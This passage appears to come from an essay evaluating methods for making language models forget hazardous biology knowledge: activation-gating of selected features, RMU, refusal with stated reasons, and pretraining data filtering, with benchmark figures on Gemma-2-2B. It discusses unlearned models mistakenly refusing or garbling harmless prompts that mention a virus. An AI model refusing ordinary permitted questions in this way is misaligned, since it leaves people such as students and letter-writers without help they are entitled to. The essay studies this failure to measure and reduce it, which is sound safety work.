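\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens that activate a selected feature}}{T}.
$$

If $\rho(x)$ exceeds a threshold, the software sets all the selected features to a large negative value at every token, which disrupts the answer. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged.

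This should work well for the person who pastes in a letter. If "SARS-CoV-2" accounts for 8 of the letter's 200 tokens and activates a feature on each, $\rho$ is only 4%. The nursing student may be worse off, because a short question about how vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 work could activate a feature on most of its tokens. If a prompt combines a hazardous question with a harmless one, the model could also fail to answer either one, because the intervention covers every token.

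Muhamed and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on WikiText, so about one harmless passage in twenty causes a false alarm. The rate for biology questions could be much higher, because in one version of the method they chose the features by searching a public catalogue for "Biology", and the results included a feature for biological terms and concepts in general.

Their tests on harmless questions can't settle this. Using Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, they compared the methods on 305 MMLU questions about history, geography, computer science and human ageing:

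| Method | WMDP-Bio | Harmless MMLU questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.36 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.47 | 7.21 |
| Gated features | 29.6 | 99.34 | 7.78 |

The base model scores 100 because Muhamed and colleagues kept only questions that it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. They then chose settings for each method that preserved at least 99% of the model's MMLU accuracy, so the harmless scores were bound to be high. Questions that a model answers correctly in every order are also among the least likely to show a mild disturbance. The gate removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU at this level of accuracy, but these results don't suggest that it does less damage on harmless prompts.

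None of the harmless questions used to test the biology gate were about biology. The test of the cybersecurity gate did include college biology, and both methods scored 100 there, but biology is far from the hacking content that gate is meant to detect.

A comparison with an earlier method by Farrell and colleagues gives better evidence that the context matters. That method suppresses a feature wherever it appears, regardless of the rest of the prompt. When Muhamed and colleagues made this suppression strong enough to remove the hazardous knowledge, MMLU accuracy fell, while the gated version stayed above 99%. An insertion test would show whether the advantage extends to stray forget terms. The gate slows the model by about 4 to 7%.

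### Refusing with a reason

Liao and colleagues want an unlearned model to give a coherent explanation when it declines to answer. This would help even when the model wrongly declines a harmless prompt. If the model says it won't discuss a dangerous virus, someone writing a letter can remove the virus's name and try again. If they got only a string of slashes, they wouldn't know what had gone wrong.

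Training a model to refuse doesn't by itself stop it from reacting to hazardous words in harmless prompts, as the large drops in the two DPO models' accuracy showed. The written reasoning in Liao and colleagues' method could help the model identify when a letter only mentions a virus.

The formal definition of the task assumes that the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep don't overlap. This is reasonable for a geography question but doubtful for introductory virology, where the same fact may belong to both. A test of this approach should therefore count mistaken refusals on unrelated questions separately from those on neighbouring science, and check whether the stated reason for each refusal fits the prompt.

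### Leaving the hazardous text out from the start

Developers can avoid unlearning altogether by filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). A model trained this way never learns to push its activations toward a random target, so a stray "SARS-CoV-2" should disrupt it no more than any other out-of-place phrase.

The risk to harmless prompts comes from the filter. A keyword filter that discards every document mentioning SARS-CoV-2 would also discard travel advice and vaccine leaflets. The model would learn little about these subjects and might give the nursing student a fluent but wrong answer, which is harder to notice than gibberish. A filter that classifies whole documents by their content could keep more of these harmless documents.

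Only a developer who trains a model from scratch can use this approach. Testing it also requires a different control, a second model trained in the same way on the unfiltered data, because no earlier version of the model has the missing knowledge.
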